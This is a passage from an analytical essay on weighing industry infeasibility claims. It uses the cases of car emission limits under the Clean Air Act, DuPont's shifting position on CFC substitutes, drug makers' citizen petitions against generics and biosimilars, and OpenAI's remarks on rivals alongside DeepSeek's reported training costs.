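Under the Act, a company applying for a postponement had to prove that effective technology was not available. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit moved part of this burden of proof to the government. If the EPA refused a postponement because it predicted that the technology would be ready, it had to show in detail that its method of prediction was reasonable and reliable.

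The judges' reason was that the two possible mistakes had unequal costs. A postponement that proved unnecessary would mean slightly dirtier air for a year. If the EPA wrongly refused one, car production might stop, with damage to jobs and the whole economy. Suppose the second mistake is ten times as costly as the first. The EPA should then refuse only if the probability p that the industry can comply satisfies

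p × 1 > (1 − p) × 10, so p > 10/11, or about 91%.

An official can therefore think that an industry's infeasibility claim is probably wrong and still be right to grant more time. But the rule rewards companies for being unprepared, since a wrong refusal does the most harm when they have done the least to get ready. The Act required applicants to have made good-faith efforts to comply, which was meant to prevent this.

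In April Ruckelshaus granted the extra year but set interim limits for 1975. The limits were stricter in California, where he expected them to require converters on every new car. California bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, so the companies would gain experience on a smaller scale first. GM and Ford had said a limited introduction was feasible.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
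|---|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal limits for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Original limits for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Interim limits for 1975, most states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim limits for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |

Most new cars nationwide had converters when the 1975 models went on sale, although Ruckelshaus had thought most models could meet the national limits without them. The industry avoided the widespread stoppages it had feared, but this does not prove the warning wrong, because the companies had looser limits to meet and could choose how many converters to fit.

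After several more postponements, the original hydrocarbon limit applied from the 1980 models and the original carbon monoxide limit from 1981. Congress replaced the nitrogen oxide limit for 1976 with a looser one, which took effect in 1981. The industry was therefore probably right that it could not meet the 1975 limits on all its cars by 1975, and Ruckelshaus had been too optimistic in 1972. Any claim that conventional cars could never meet those limits was false. The industry was also right about the nitrogen oxide deadline, and Congress never made it meet the original limit.

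The companies' testimony in 1973 also varied more than their statements in the early 1960s, with GM and Ford less pessimistic than Chrysler. The consent decree may have contributed, because it barred the companies from making joint statements to regulators about their ability to meet a standard unless the agency had authorised them in writing. The ban was due to expire after ten years. Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982) records that the Justice Department agreed with the companies not to renew the decree, but that the court withdrew its approval in November 1981 because they had not followed the required procedure.

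### How often predicted costs are too high

Companies that call a rule infeasible often mean that it would cost too much. In 1971 the car makers' informal estimates for meeting the 1975 limits ran from $80 to $600 per car. In 1973 the Academy estimated that the controls on a 1975 car with a catalyst would cost about $160 more than those on a 1973 model, including $57 for the catalyst itself. The EPA's staff broadly agreed. The Academy's figure is close to the bottom of the industry's range, though both were forecasts and may not cover exactly the same equipment.

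*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared the predicted direct costs of 25 environmental and workplace safety rules with later assessments. The predicted total was too high for 12 rules, too low for 6 and about right for the other 7. These predictions came mainly from the regulatory agencies, so the study does not measure how much companies exaggerate.

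The agencies' figures may still contain some of the companies' bias. *Do Regulatory Agencies Overestimate the Compliance Costs of Their Regulations?*, a paper submitted to the White House budget office, points out that agencies rely on what companies report about themselves, which gives the companies an incentive to overestimate their costs. The data are often confidential, so nobody else can check them.

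Exaggeration is only one possible reason for a cost estimate that proves too high. Harrington and his co-authors found that estimates of a rule's total cost were often too high because the rule cut emissions by less than expected, for instance when some firms did not comply. Where the estimated cost per unit of pollution cut was too high, they found that unexpected innovation appeared to be an important factor, especially for rules that used economic incentives.

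An honest forecaster can easily miss such innovation. Suppose the only known way to meet a standard costs $300 per car, and there is an even chance that research will find a $100 way before the deadline. A forecaster who counts only proven methods will say $300, but the average cost will be $200, because companies will adopt the cheaper method if they find it and can use the old one if they don't. The rule makes the discovery more likely by creating a market for the cheaper method. Forecasts can also be too low, as when a method that works in the laboratory proves difficult to mass-produce.

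Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) draws lessons from errors in estimating costs, including those in the EPA's reappraisal of its mercury rule. Regulators can let companies choose how to comply, which generally lowers costs, and can include an escape hatch in case costs turn out much higher than expected. The one-year postponement in the Clean Air Act was an early example of an escape hatch.

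Other surveys of past rules have also found that most of the cost predictions they examined were too high, but the pattern may not be general. The surveys combine rules from different regulators, industries and periods, and nobody picked the rules at random. The "actual" costs are also estimates. Averaging the ratios of predicted to actual cost can mislead too. If one rule costs half what the agency predicted and another costs twice what it predicted, the errors are equal and opposite, yet the average ratio is (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25, which looks like a tendency to overestimate.

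The counts in Harrington's study are not conclusive either. Predictions were too high for 12 of the 18 rules with a clear error. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely and the errors were independent, 12 or more overestimates would occur about 12% of the time.

Agencies with no competitive stake overestimated the cost of about half the rules in the study, so a company's overestimate is weak evidence of dishonesty. An internal document that contradicts the company's public claim, as Ford's did, is much stronger evidence.

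## DuPont on replacing CFCs

The car makers fought pollution limits that they expected to hurt their business. DuPont, an American chemical company, resisted limits on CFCs, one of its best-known products, for about twelve years, then supported them when it could expect to profit from the replacements. The danger from CFCs was real both when DuPont opposed the limits and when it supported them.

DuPont sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of chemicals, as Freon. CFCs are neither flammable nor poisonous, and manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, blow foam and clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs, which are too stable to break down near the ground, drift up into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone, the gas that shields the earth from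 much of the sun's harmful radiation. The reaction does not use up the chlorine, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

### A pledge and a lost market

According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), DuPont then had more than half of US CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. By 1975 its officials had pledged to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". The pledge cost DuPont nothing at the time, and the company could decide for itself which research was credible. Meanwhile, it asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for more research, and warned that businesses connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

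Customers acted before the government did. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced it would remove CFCs from its aerosols, and other large companies followed, putting up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The National Academy of Sciences supported Molina and Rowland's conclusions in 1976. US agencies banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in March 1978, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993).

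European producers went on selling CFCs for aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that US manufacturers lost 20% of the global market by acting alone. American factories now had too much capacity, and the price of CFCs did not rise in real terms for more than a decade. This left DuPont with a large business that made little profit.

### Ten years of research

DuPont spent about $70 million on CFC substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005). In 1979 it reported that substitutes were possible in principle, but that every one had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and would need ten years of research. That is the paraphrase given by Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, in a reply in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011). Most people concluded that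 the effort would be very hard and might fail, and Parson thinks DuPont intended them to.

The scientific warnings were getting worse. In December 1979 the Academy estimated that emissions at the 1977 level would eventually destroy 16.5% of the ozone layer, plus or minus 11.5 percentage points. In October 1980 the EPA said it was considering a freeze on US production. The industry replied that nobody should act until measurements showed a significant loss of ozone. Rabin, in *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons*, objected that such measurements might arrive only after emissions had passed a tolerable level. Rabin had just spent a year at the EPA, but the objection follows from the theory, since CFCs take years to reach the stratosphere. DuPont helped set up a trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the EPA's plan.

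The incoming Reagan administration had little interest in the plan. According to Parson, DuPont and the other producers ended their research on substitutes within a year of the threat receding. The Academy did not cut its estimate to between 2% and 4% until its reports of 1982 and 1983, so if Parson's dates are right, the producers could not have based their decision on those reports. By January 1981, newer data had lowered the figure only to about 10%. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, gave a commercial reason, writing that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

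### Infeasible at what price?

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. In mid-1986 the EPA asked DuPont to present what it knew about substitutes. Parson says the company had done no research since 1979 and repeated what it had said then. This time, with help from environmental advocates and EPA officials, the audience took this to mean that some substitutes would probably work, after several more years of development and at a higher price.

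That June two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began modelling the effect of growing CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Management accepted their advice that the world should hold production at its existing level. In a position statement dated 26 September 1986, DuPont supported an international agreement to limit emissions but maintained that current levels posed no immediate hazard. It also said substitutes could be sold in volume in "roughly five years" if someone provided "the necessary incentives". The company needed the time to test the substitutes for toxicity, build factories and let customers change their equipment.

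DuPont's estimate fell from ten years to five with no research in between. The two figures may cover different stages of the work, and the first is Parson's paraphrase. But in the later statement, DuPont also said that what was missing was a market.

Suppose a $500 refrigerator contains $1 worth of CFC, and a substitute costs $5. No manufacturer will pay $4 more for something that cools no better, so a company that spends millions developing the substitute will lose its money. If the government limits CFCs for everyone, all manufacturers have to pay the extra $4, refrigerators cost 0.8% more, and the same substitute has a market. The real figures were similar. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont's substitutes were projected to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, which made up only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or air conditioner.

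DuPont could truthfully tell its shareholders in 1980 that substitutes were not worth developing, because they would not have been profitable at current prices. A regulator who took that to mean substitutes were infeasible would have been mistaken, because those prices depended on the regulator's own decision. When a company calls something infeasible, an official can ask at what price it would become feasible, how long it would take, and whether the answer would change if every competitor faced the same rule.

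But some of the difficulty was technical. The Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that DuPont had recently tested a promising cleaning solvent for safety and found it highly toxic to laboratory animals.

DuPont was also thinking mainly of replacements it could sell. In *Technical Options for Reducing Chlorofluorocarbon Emissions* (1982), Mooz, Dole and colleagues examined about 100 ways to cut emissions, including different products and working practices. They found nine that looked practical without seriously harming the national economy. Electronics companies later switched to water-based cleaning, or to processes that needed none, before DuPont had a new solvent for them. The switch undercut the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business.

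### From a freeze to a phase-out

DuPont had agreed to limits but not to deep cuts. When the US delegation pushed for the elimination of CFCs, the American producers "screamed bloody murder", in Parson's words, and insisted that the alternatives were unproven. DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, and the EPA wanted ten. DuPont did support the final agreement, the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, which committed its members to halve production of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998.

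On 16 September 1987, the day governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a research aircraft flew into the ozone hole and measured chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine attacks ozone, at about 500 times normal levels (C&EN, 1988). Even so, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, said in early March 1988 that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". DuPont was then selling $600 million worth of CFCs a year, and three senators had recently written to remind it of its old pledge.

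In mid-March an international scientific panel, on which McFarland was the only industry member, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already declined by 1.7% to 3%. On 24 March DuPont called for a total phase-out. The Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* (1988) called this a dramatic reversal.

DuPont's view of what was possible kept changing. In January 1990 it told Congress that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site that collects failed industry predictions. By October 1991 DuPont had substitutes to sell. That month it moved its own phase-out forward to 1996, citing new evidence of faster ozone loss, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991).

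### Profit, evidence or fear of regulation

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont's economic interests helped shape the international rules, along with the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation. CFCs were a cheap commodity. The substitutes were hard to make, so only a few large companies could compete and margins would be higher, but nobody would buy the substitutes until governments restricted CFCs. In the meantime, a limit on supply would raise the price of the CFCs still on sale. The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*, from August 1988, reported an EPA projection that the five American producers would gain about $7 billion in profits from the Protocol and the resulting shortages. DuPont and the environmental groups formed a bootlegger-and-Baptist coalition, which Maxwell and Briscoe call "the green and the greedy".

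A stronger version of this explanation is that DuPont already had a substitute. European producers feared this in 1986. Parson calls the story false and traces it to a 1993 paper based on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British competitor, who had their own reasons to believe it. Roger Pielke Jr. replied, in an exchange reproduced in *Lost in ozone again* (2011), that in 1980 DuPont had patented a process for making HFC-134a, the leading substitute.

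Both can be right, because a company can patent a process long before anyone has built a factory to run it or a refrigerator that works with the product. In 1988 observers did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a before 1993. DuPont had a head start, but much of the work on substitutes came after the Protocol. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, compared CFC substitutes with molecules that have similar uses but are unrelated to ozone, and found that the Protocol triggered a substantial increase in research and patents on the substitutes.

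Scientific evidence is most plausible as DuPont's motive in March 1988, because the evidence changed in the three weeks between Heckert's statement and the announcement, while substitutes and prices hardly did. A DuPont official testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Even if that is true, it may prove little, because management had decided in 1986 that the future lay in substitutes, and managers knew that the panel's findings would bring stricter rules.

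Fear of rules that applied only in the United States best explains why DuPont wanted a worldwide agreement. The aerosol ban had already shown that such rules could help European competitors, and in 1986 Steed thought more were inevitable unless the industry acted. DuPont's argument for a global limit served its own interests, but it was also correct. The EPA had calculated that if the United States alone cut emissions by 70%, the eventual loss of ozone would fall only from 32% to 26%. DuPont may also have feared lawsuits, but Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, do not mention this fear. A person with skin cancer could also hardly have shown whose CFCs were to blame.

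These motives would sometimes have led to different behaviour. A company that cared only about profit from substitutes might have welcomed the freeze that the EPA proposed in 1980. Palmer and Quinn (1981), in *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap*, estimated that such a freeze would cost the US economy up to $342 million, but would shift up to twelve times that amount from CFC users to others. DuPont opposed the freeze, though it could not be sure of collecting that money, and European producers would have been free to expand. DuPont also stopped its research when the latest estimate of ozone loss was still about 10%, which a company that followed only the science would be unlikely to do.

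The threat of regulation fits the timing better, since the research stopped when the threat faded and resumed when it returned. But in 1988 the threat and the evidence arrived together, so their effects cannot be separated. Internal profit forecasts from before and after June 1986 would help, as would records of what managers expected Congress to do in March 1988.

### The cost of getting DuPont wrong

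Officials who dismissed DuPont's 1986 statement as self-serving would have ignored an estimate from the company that knew most about the substitutes, just as negotiations were getting under way. The estimate was good, since DuPont announced in 1989 that it would begin commercial production of HFC-134a by the end of 1990, a little over four years after the statement. Officials would also have ignored an admission by the world's largest seller of CFCs that continued growth was dangerous. Falkner credits DuPont's change of position with breaking the industry's united opposition to international limits.

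DuPont's hope of profit even gave the estimate some support, because the company could earn nothing from substitutes it could not make. It committed more than $30 million to developing them in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. Regulators used the estimate without accepting DuPont's preferred timetable of 20 to 30 years.

The harm from trusting DuPont's 1980 position is easier to see, because the government in effect did what the company asked. It added no new limits on CFCs until after the Montreal Protocol. World production, which had fallen in the 1970s, had returned to its earlier peak by 1986, and CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. The producers also lost about five years of research. If DuPont had continued its research in 1980 and the work had taken as long as it did after 1986, HFC-134a might have been on sale by about 1985, the year scientists announced the ozone hole.

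## Drug makers on generic and biosimilar copies

Makers of brand-name drugs have filed hundreds of objections to competing products since 2001, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must answer each one, so we can count how often such claims succeed. This is a broader record than the DuPont case, which involved one company whose claims took decades to settle.

A *generic* has the same active ingredient as a brand-name drug. Before 1984, its maker had to run its own long, expensive trials. The Hatch-Waxman Act of that year let generic makers rely on the brand's trials and show only that their copy is *bioequivalent*, meaning that the body absorbs the same amount of the drug at the same rate. *Citizen Petitions* (Carrier and Wander, 2012) reports that the first generic costs 5% to 25% less than the brand and that a second brings the price down to about half the brand's. The brand loses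 45% to 90% of its market share within a year.

Anyone can file a *citizen petition* asking the FDA to take or refrain from an action. A brand-name drug maker can use one to ask the FDA to reject a generic or require more tests of it. Even if the FDA denies the petition, filing it shortly before a patent expires can delay a generic that is otherwise ready to sell, because officials are reluctant to approve a drug while a warning about it is unanswered.

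### What a month of delay is worth

In December 2005 Biovail, which had developed the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL, petitioned the FDA to require extra tests of all generic versions, partly to guard against seizures. The FDA had already tentatively approved a generic from Anchen Pharmaceuticals, and only Biovail's patent suit was blocking it. Biovail lost the suit on 1 August 2006. On 14 December the FDA rejected the substance of the petition and approved Anchen's generic. According to Carrier and Wander, only the petition kept the generic off the market between the court's ruling and the FDA's approval.

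Wellbutrin XL had US sales of $1.67 billion in 2006, or about $139 million a month. Suppose generics had taken two-thirds of those sales and charged 40% less:

- revenue the brand would have lost: 139 × 2/3 ≈ $93 million a month
- savings for buyers: 93 × 0.4 ≈ $37 million a month

The second result matches the monthly cost to consumers that Carrier and Wander cite. They also say the delay earned Biovail an extra $600 million, but that figure is the drug's total sales over the period, and Biovail would have made some of those sales without the delay. On the assumptions above, the extra revenue was about $410 million.

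A petition costs very little by comparison. If one cost $1 million to prepare, it would pay for itself with just over a 1% chance of delaying such a rival by a month, even if the FDA was certain to deny it. The cost is far below the gain whether the claim is true or false, so filing a petition is not by itself a costly signal in Spence's sense.

### How often the FDA agreed

Carrier and Wander looked for every petition about current or pending drugs from 2001 to 2010 and found 258. Brands filed 68% of them, and more than three-quarters of the brands' petitions targeted generics. Carrier and Wander had to interpret many of the rulings. For example, the FDA formally "granted" part of Biovail's petition but only agreed to require tests it already required, so the researchers counted it as a denial. They left out 16 rulings that were truly mixed and 81 petitions for which they could find no response.

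Congress tried to curb the abuse of petitions in 2007 with a law known as section 505(q). The FDA may not delay a generic because of a petition unless the delay is necessary to protect public health. It must answer the petition within 180 days, which Congress later cut to 150. Petitioners have to certify that they are not withholding unfavourable information, and the FDA can dismiss a petition at once if its main purpose is delay and it raises no valid issue on its face. The law did not discourage brands at first. Counting only petitions that received a ruling, brands filed 28 against generics in the three years before the law and 47 in the three years after.

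Carrier and Minniti, in *Citizen Petitions* (2016), a follow-up with the same main title, examined all 124 petitions filed under section 505(q) from 2011 to 2015. The average petition grew from 14 pages to 32, and the FDA denied 30 of the 31 longer-than-average petitions it ruled on. It also denied 49 of the 50 filed within six months of the expiry of a patent or other legal protection. Bayer filed one a day before the patent on its contraceptive device Mirena expired.

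The longest series comes from FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications*, which covers section 505(q) petitions resolved up to September 2023.

| Source and period | Petitions counted | Granted | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier and Wander, 2001–2010 | 161 with a clear ruling | 19% | 81% |
| The same, brands against generics only | 92 | 20% | 80% |
| Carrier and Minniti, 2011–2015 | 109 rulings | 8% | 92% |
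| The same, filed within six months of an expiry | 50 | 2% | 98% |
| FDA, fiscal years 2008–2023 | 265 resolved | 4% | 71% |

The remaining quarter of the FDA's count consists of 58 mixed rulings and 8 withdrawn petitions. Carrier and Minniti judged that 6 of the 23 mixed rulings in their period were effectively grants. If the same share applies to the FDA's 58, petitioners succeeded in about 10% of all rulings. Counting every mixed ruling as a success would raise this to 26%. The fall from 19% to 8% between the two academic studies may also overstate the change, because the first study included petitions unrelated to a pending generic.

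Few companies now use the procedure against pending applications. The FDA received four such petitions in fiscal 2023, and none delayed any of the 841 approvals it gave that year under the shortened procedures for copies and modified drugs. The agency thinks its 2019 guidance may have helped. In it, the agency said it would refer petitions to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, if they were filed mainly to cause delay. FDA's *Fifteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* records one such referral, in December 2021.

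### What a denial does and does not prove

An official who receives a brand's petition against a generic, and knows nothing else about it, can start from a chance of roughly one in ten that the FDA will find some merit in it. That chance alone doesn't give the likelihood ratio for the odds rule, which also depends on how often generics that draw no petition have faults the FDA would otherwise miss. If 3% of those generics had such faults, and 8% of the generics that drew a petition did, the petition would have raised the odds from 3/97 to 8/92, a ratio of about 2.8. The petition would then be informative even though 92% of such petitions fail.

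The rates also cover more than claims of danger. Only 13% of the brands' petitions in Carrier and Wander's sample challenged a drug's safety outright, while 28% asked for bioequivalence studies and 20% for other studies. Some of these requests may have reflected a real risk that the FDA was already guarding against. The FDA also counts a petition as denied when it rejects a request without commenting on the substance.

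Petitioners with less to gain did no better. The FDA granted 28% of petitions from generic makers but none from the remaining group, which included universities, doctors and hospitals. That group also included law firms whose clients Carrier and Wander could not identify, so it was not wholly disinterested. Still, its results suggest that the FDA rejects most petitions whoever sends them, so a high denial rate is weak evidence that brands in particular act in bad faith.

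The timing of petitions is better evidence. According to GaBI Online's *Delaying generics using citizen petitions*, a study looked at 158 petitions from 2000 to 2012 that could have delayed a generic, and found that 60 arrived in the last year before the FDA approved it. An honest worry could also lead a company to petition when approval was near. But the FDA complained that many petitions relied on data the petitioner had possessed well before filing, and a company that believed patients were at risk would have had little reason to wait. Half of the petitions filed against generics between 2004 and 2006 questioned bioequivalence long after the generic makers had done their studies.

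Some petitions had merit. Salix, the maker of the bowel drug Colazal, asked for several additional tests of generics. The FDA refused most of them, but because the drug's labelling had changed, it agreed to require generic makers to compare patients who had eaten with patients who had not. Only one of the 50 late petitions succeeded. It concerned Suboxone, a treatment for opioid addiction, and the FDA agreed that a generic's maker should supply data showing that its product contained minimal impurities. Carrier and Minniti also report that, between fiscal 2008 and 2015, six petitions led the FDA to delay eight generics for between 9 and 138 days, which the law allows only to protect public health. If officials had rejected every late petition from a brand, they would have been right 98% of the time but would not have required the impurity data for Suboxone.

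### The Vancocin case

The FTC sued the maker of Vancocin, an antibiotic for a life-threatening gut infection. The FTC counted 46 filings by the company with regulators and courts between March 2006 and April 2012, including 24 connected with citizen petitions, according to Citeline's *Shire's Citizen Petitions Too Old For FTC Action*. In April 2012 the FDA dismissed the company's petition as "unsupported" and approved three generics. Vancocin lost 70% of its sales within a few months, according to FDLI's *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2020).

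The FTC sued Shire ViroPharma in February 2017, alleging that the filings were shams that had cost buyers hundreds of millions of dollars. By then Shire no longer owned Vancocin. The law the FTC relied on lets it sue a company that "is violating" or "is about to violate" the rules, and in February 2019 a federal appeals court held that this did not cover conduct that had ended years earlier. Dechert's *The Third Circuit Clips the Federal Trade Commission’s Wings* (2019) points out that neither the trial court nor the appeals court considered whether the filings were shams.

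The case therefore does not establish that the company knew its objections were baseless, but it shows how weak the penalty for a false claim can be. The FDA plainly rejected the claim, yet the attempt to punish it came almost five years later and failed.

### Too complex to copy

Teva's multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone earned $3 billion a year. In eight petitions to the FDA between 2008 and 2015, Teva argued that the drug was so complex that no generic could be shown to contain the same active ingredient unless its maker met extra conditions. Two of the petitions ran to more than 130 pages. The FDA denied all eight, the last on 16 April 2015, the same day it approved a generic from the Swiss company Sandoz.

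The argument is stronger for *biologics*, drugs that companies make in living cells, than for Copaxone, which chemists synthesise. An antibody used as a drug has more than 20,000 atoms, compared with 21 in a molecule of aspirin. The cells also attach sugars to the protein, in patterns that vary with the type of cell and the conditions in the tank. A rival does not have the original maker's cells or its exact process, so it can make only a close copy, called a *biosimilar*. Small differences might make the copy less effective or provoke the patient's immune system to make antibodies against it.

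Around 2000, some kidney patients who took Eprex, a version of the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, developed antibodies that attacked both the drug and their own hormone, so their bodies almost stopped making red blood cells. The cases followed a change in one of the drug's stabilising ingredients, though researchers still dispute the exact cause. Researchers later stopped a trial of a biosimilar of the same hormone after two patients developed the same kind of antibodies.

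But Eprex was itself a brand-name drug, from Johnson & Johnson. Makers of original biologics often change their manufacturing processes, and regulators usually let them show by laboratory comparison that the new version matches the old one, without another trial of whether it works. The judges in the Hush-A-Phone case asked whether AT&T objected to the same distortion when something else caused it. Asking the same of drug makers reveals a weakness in their argument. If laboratory tests can show that a company's new version is close enough to its old one, a biologic's complexity alone does not show that such tests can never do this for a competitor's copy. The competitor does have the harder task, since it starts with different cells and cannot see the original maker's records.

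Europe approved its first biosimilar in 2006, and the United States created a legal route to approval in 2010. The dispute then moved to whether patients doing well on the original drug could safely switch, and those patients are also the customers its maker most wants to keep. In 2018 Pfizer, which sells both originals and biosimilars, filed a citizen petition complaining that competitors were misleading patients and doctors about biosimilars. In December 2025 the FDA issued final guidance on how companies may advertise both kinds of product.

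### Testing the switch

The Norwegian government paid for NOR-SWITCH, a trial of switching patients to a biosimilar. It enrolled 482 adults who had been stable for at least six months on Remicade, an antibody for inflammatory diseases of the bowel, joints and skin. Investigators randomly switched half of them to a biosimilar called CT-P13, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug. The investigators decided beforehand to accept the biosimilar as no worse if they could rule out a rise of more than 15 percentage points in the share of patients whose disease worsened within a year.

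In the NOR-SWITCH trial, published in *The Lancet* in 2017, disease worsened in 26% of the patients who stayed on Remicade and 30% of those who switched to a biosimilar. After adjustment, the difference was 4.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.7 points worse after switching to 3.9 points better. Because the whole interval fell within the 15-point limit on how much worse switching could be, the biosimilar met the trial's standard for being no worse than Remicade.

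Fifteen points is a generous margin, and the result does not rule out real harm to one patient in ten. Among patients with Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, 21% worsened on Remicade and 37% on the biosimilar. The trial was too small to be reliable for any single disease, and with six diseases, one could easily look bad by chance. The maker of an original drug could still have quoted only the Crohn's figures without saying anything false. In a six-month extension, everyone took the biosimilar, and the Crohn's patients who had just switched did no worse than those who had taken it throughout the trial.

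The Norwegian government also had a stake in the result, because it pays for these drugs and biosimilars are cheaper. Random assignment and blinding limited its ability to influence it, which is one reason to trust a trial like this more than either side's assurances.

A later review, published in 2018, covered 90 studies and about 14,000 patients and found little sign that switching caused problems, but its lead author worked for Sandoz, which sells biosimilars. FDA staff, who had no product to sell, published a review in *PLOS ONE* in 2023. It pooled data on 5,252 patients who had switched in either direction between a biologic and its biosimilar, in studies of 21 biosimilars. The differences in deaths, serious side effects and patients stopping treatment were all close to zero.

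Even a review of that size provides little evidence about very rare reactions. A harm that affects 1 patient in 5,000 has about a 5% chance of appearing at least once among NOR-SWITCH's 241 switched patients and about a 65% chance among the review's 5,252. Regulators have to look for such reactions in both original drugs and copies after they go on sale.

In October 2025 the FDA proposed to stop routinely requiring *comparative efficacy trials*, in which a biosimilar's maker shows in patients that its product works as well as the original. It said that these trials took one to three years and cost $24 million on average, and that laboratory analysis was generally better at detecting differences. The requirement imposed the kind of fixed cost that keeps small companies out of the market, but it made sense when regulators had little experience with biosimilars. Under the proposal, trials could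 still be needed where other tests are not informative enough, as with a drug injected into the eye, because its level in the blood is a poor guide to its effect there.

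## OpenAI on rivals' chances and on copyrighted data

In New Delhi in June 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, dismissed the chances of start-ups that hoped to compete with his company. Nobody had to rule on his claim the way the FDA had to rule on every objection a drug maker filed, so it was tested by companies that tried to compete. In December of that year, OpenAI told a House of Lords committee that nobody could train the leading AI models without copyrighted material. Both were claims of infeasibility, and whether each was right depends on exactly what OpenAI claimed.

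### "Totally hopeless"

DailyAI quotes Rajan Anandan, a venture capitalist who used to run Google's business in India, asking Altman whether an Indian start-up could build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. *‘Not possible to build AI with $10 mn’* (Mathew, 2025) gives the budget under discussion as $10 million. Altman answered that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models" and that start-ups shouldn't try, but added that "it's your job to like try anyway". He said he believed both things.

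CoinGape's fuller version of the quote begins "The way this works is we're going to tell you". Altman was describing a custom in which the leader tells entrants to give up and they ignore it. By the odds rule, an entrant who knew the custom should hardly have changed its plans in response.

Altman's answer did not mention a budget, so it can mean either that a start-up with $10 million cannot match the best models or that no start-up can compete with OpenAI at all. In February 2025, on another visit to India, Altman chose the narrower meaning. Storyboard18 quotes him as saying that the remark was about cost "at a very specific time", and that people had perhaps taken it out of context. He still thought it was expensive to stay at the frontier of pre-trained models, but by then he was claiming only that this was difficult.

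### What $5.6 million paid for

Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had come out between Altman's visits. The first, V3, appeared in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion at a time, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. It calculated the cost of training as follows:

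| Stage | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the main body of text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Teaching it to follow instructions and reason | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The hours are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to predict that a model of V3's size would take about 2.5 million GPU hours to train. It puts the cost at only $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper computing.

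The $2 is an assumed rental price, and the total covers only the final training run. DeepSeek stated that it left out earlier research and trial runs on designs, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of the chips. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which would have cost about $51 million at $25,000 each. The later paper on DeepSeek's R1 model lists more than 100 authors, and paying 100 people $100,000 each for a year would use up the whole $10 million.

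DeepSeek had its own reasons to look cheap. A new company that can do the same work for less attracts customers, investors and recruits, and a Chinese company also gains if the US government concludes that restricting chip exports is pointless. According to CTV News, DeepSeek's announcements in January 2025 led investors around the world to sell technology shares. But DeepSeek had printed the exclusions directly below the cost table, so anyone who took $5.6 million as the cost of building a company like DeepSeek was going beyond what DeepSeek had claimed.

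### What the R1 paper disclosed

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. In September *Nature* published a peer-reviewed account, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. A table in the expanded preprint, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1*, breaks down the cost. Turning V3's base model into R1 took 147,000 chip hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. Some of that went on R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned mainly by trial and error, with a reward for each correct answer. The table leaves out preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on different chips.

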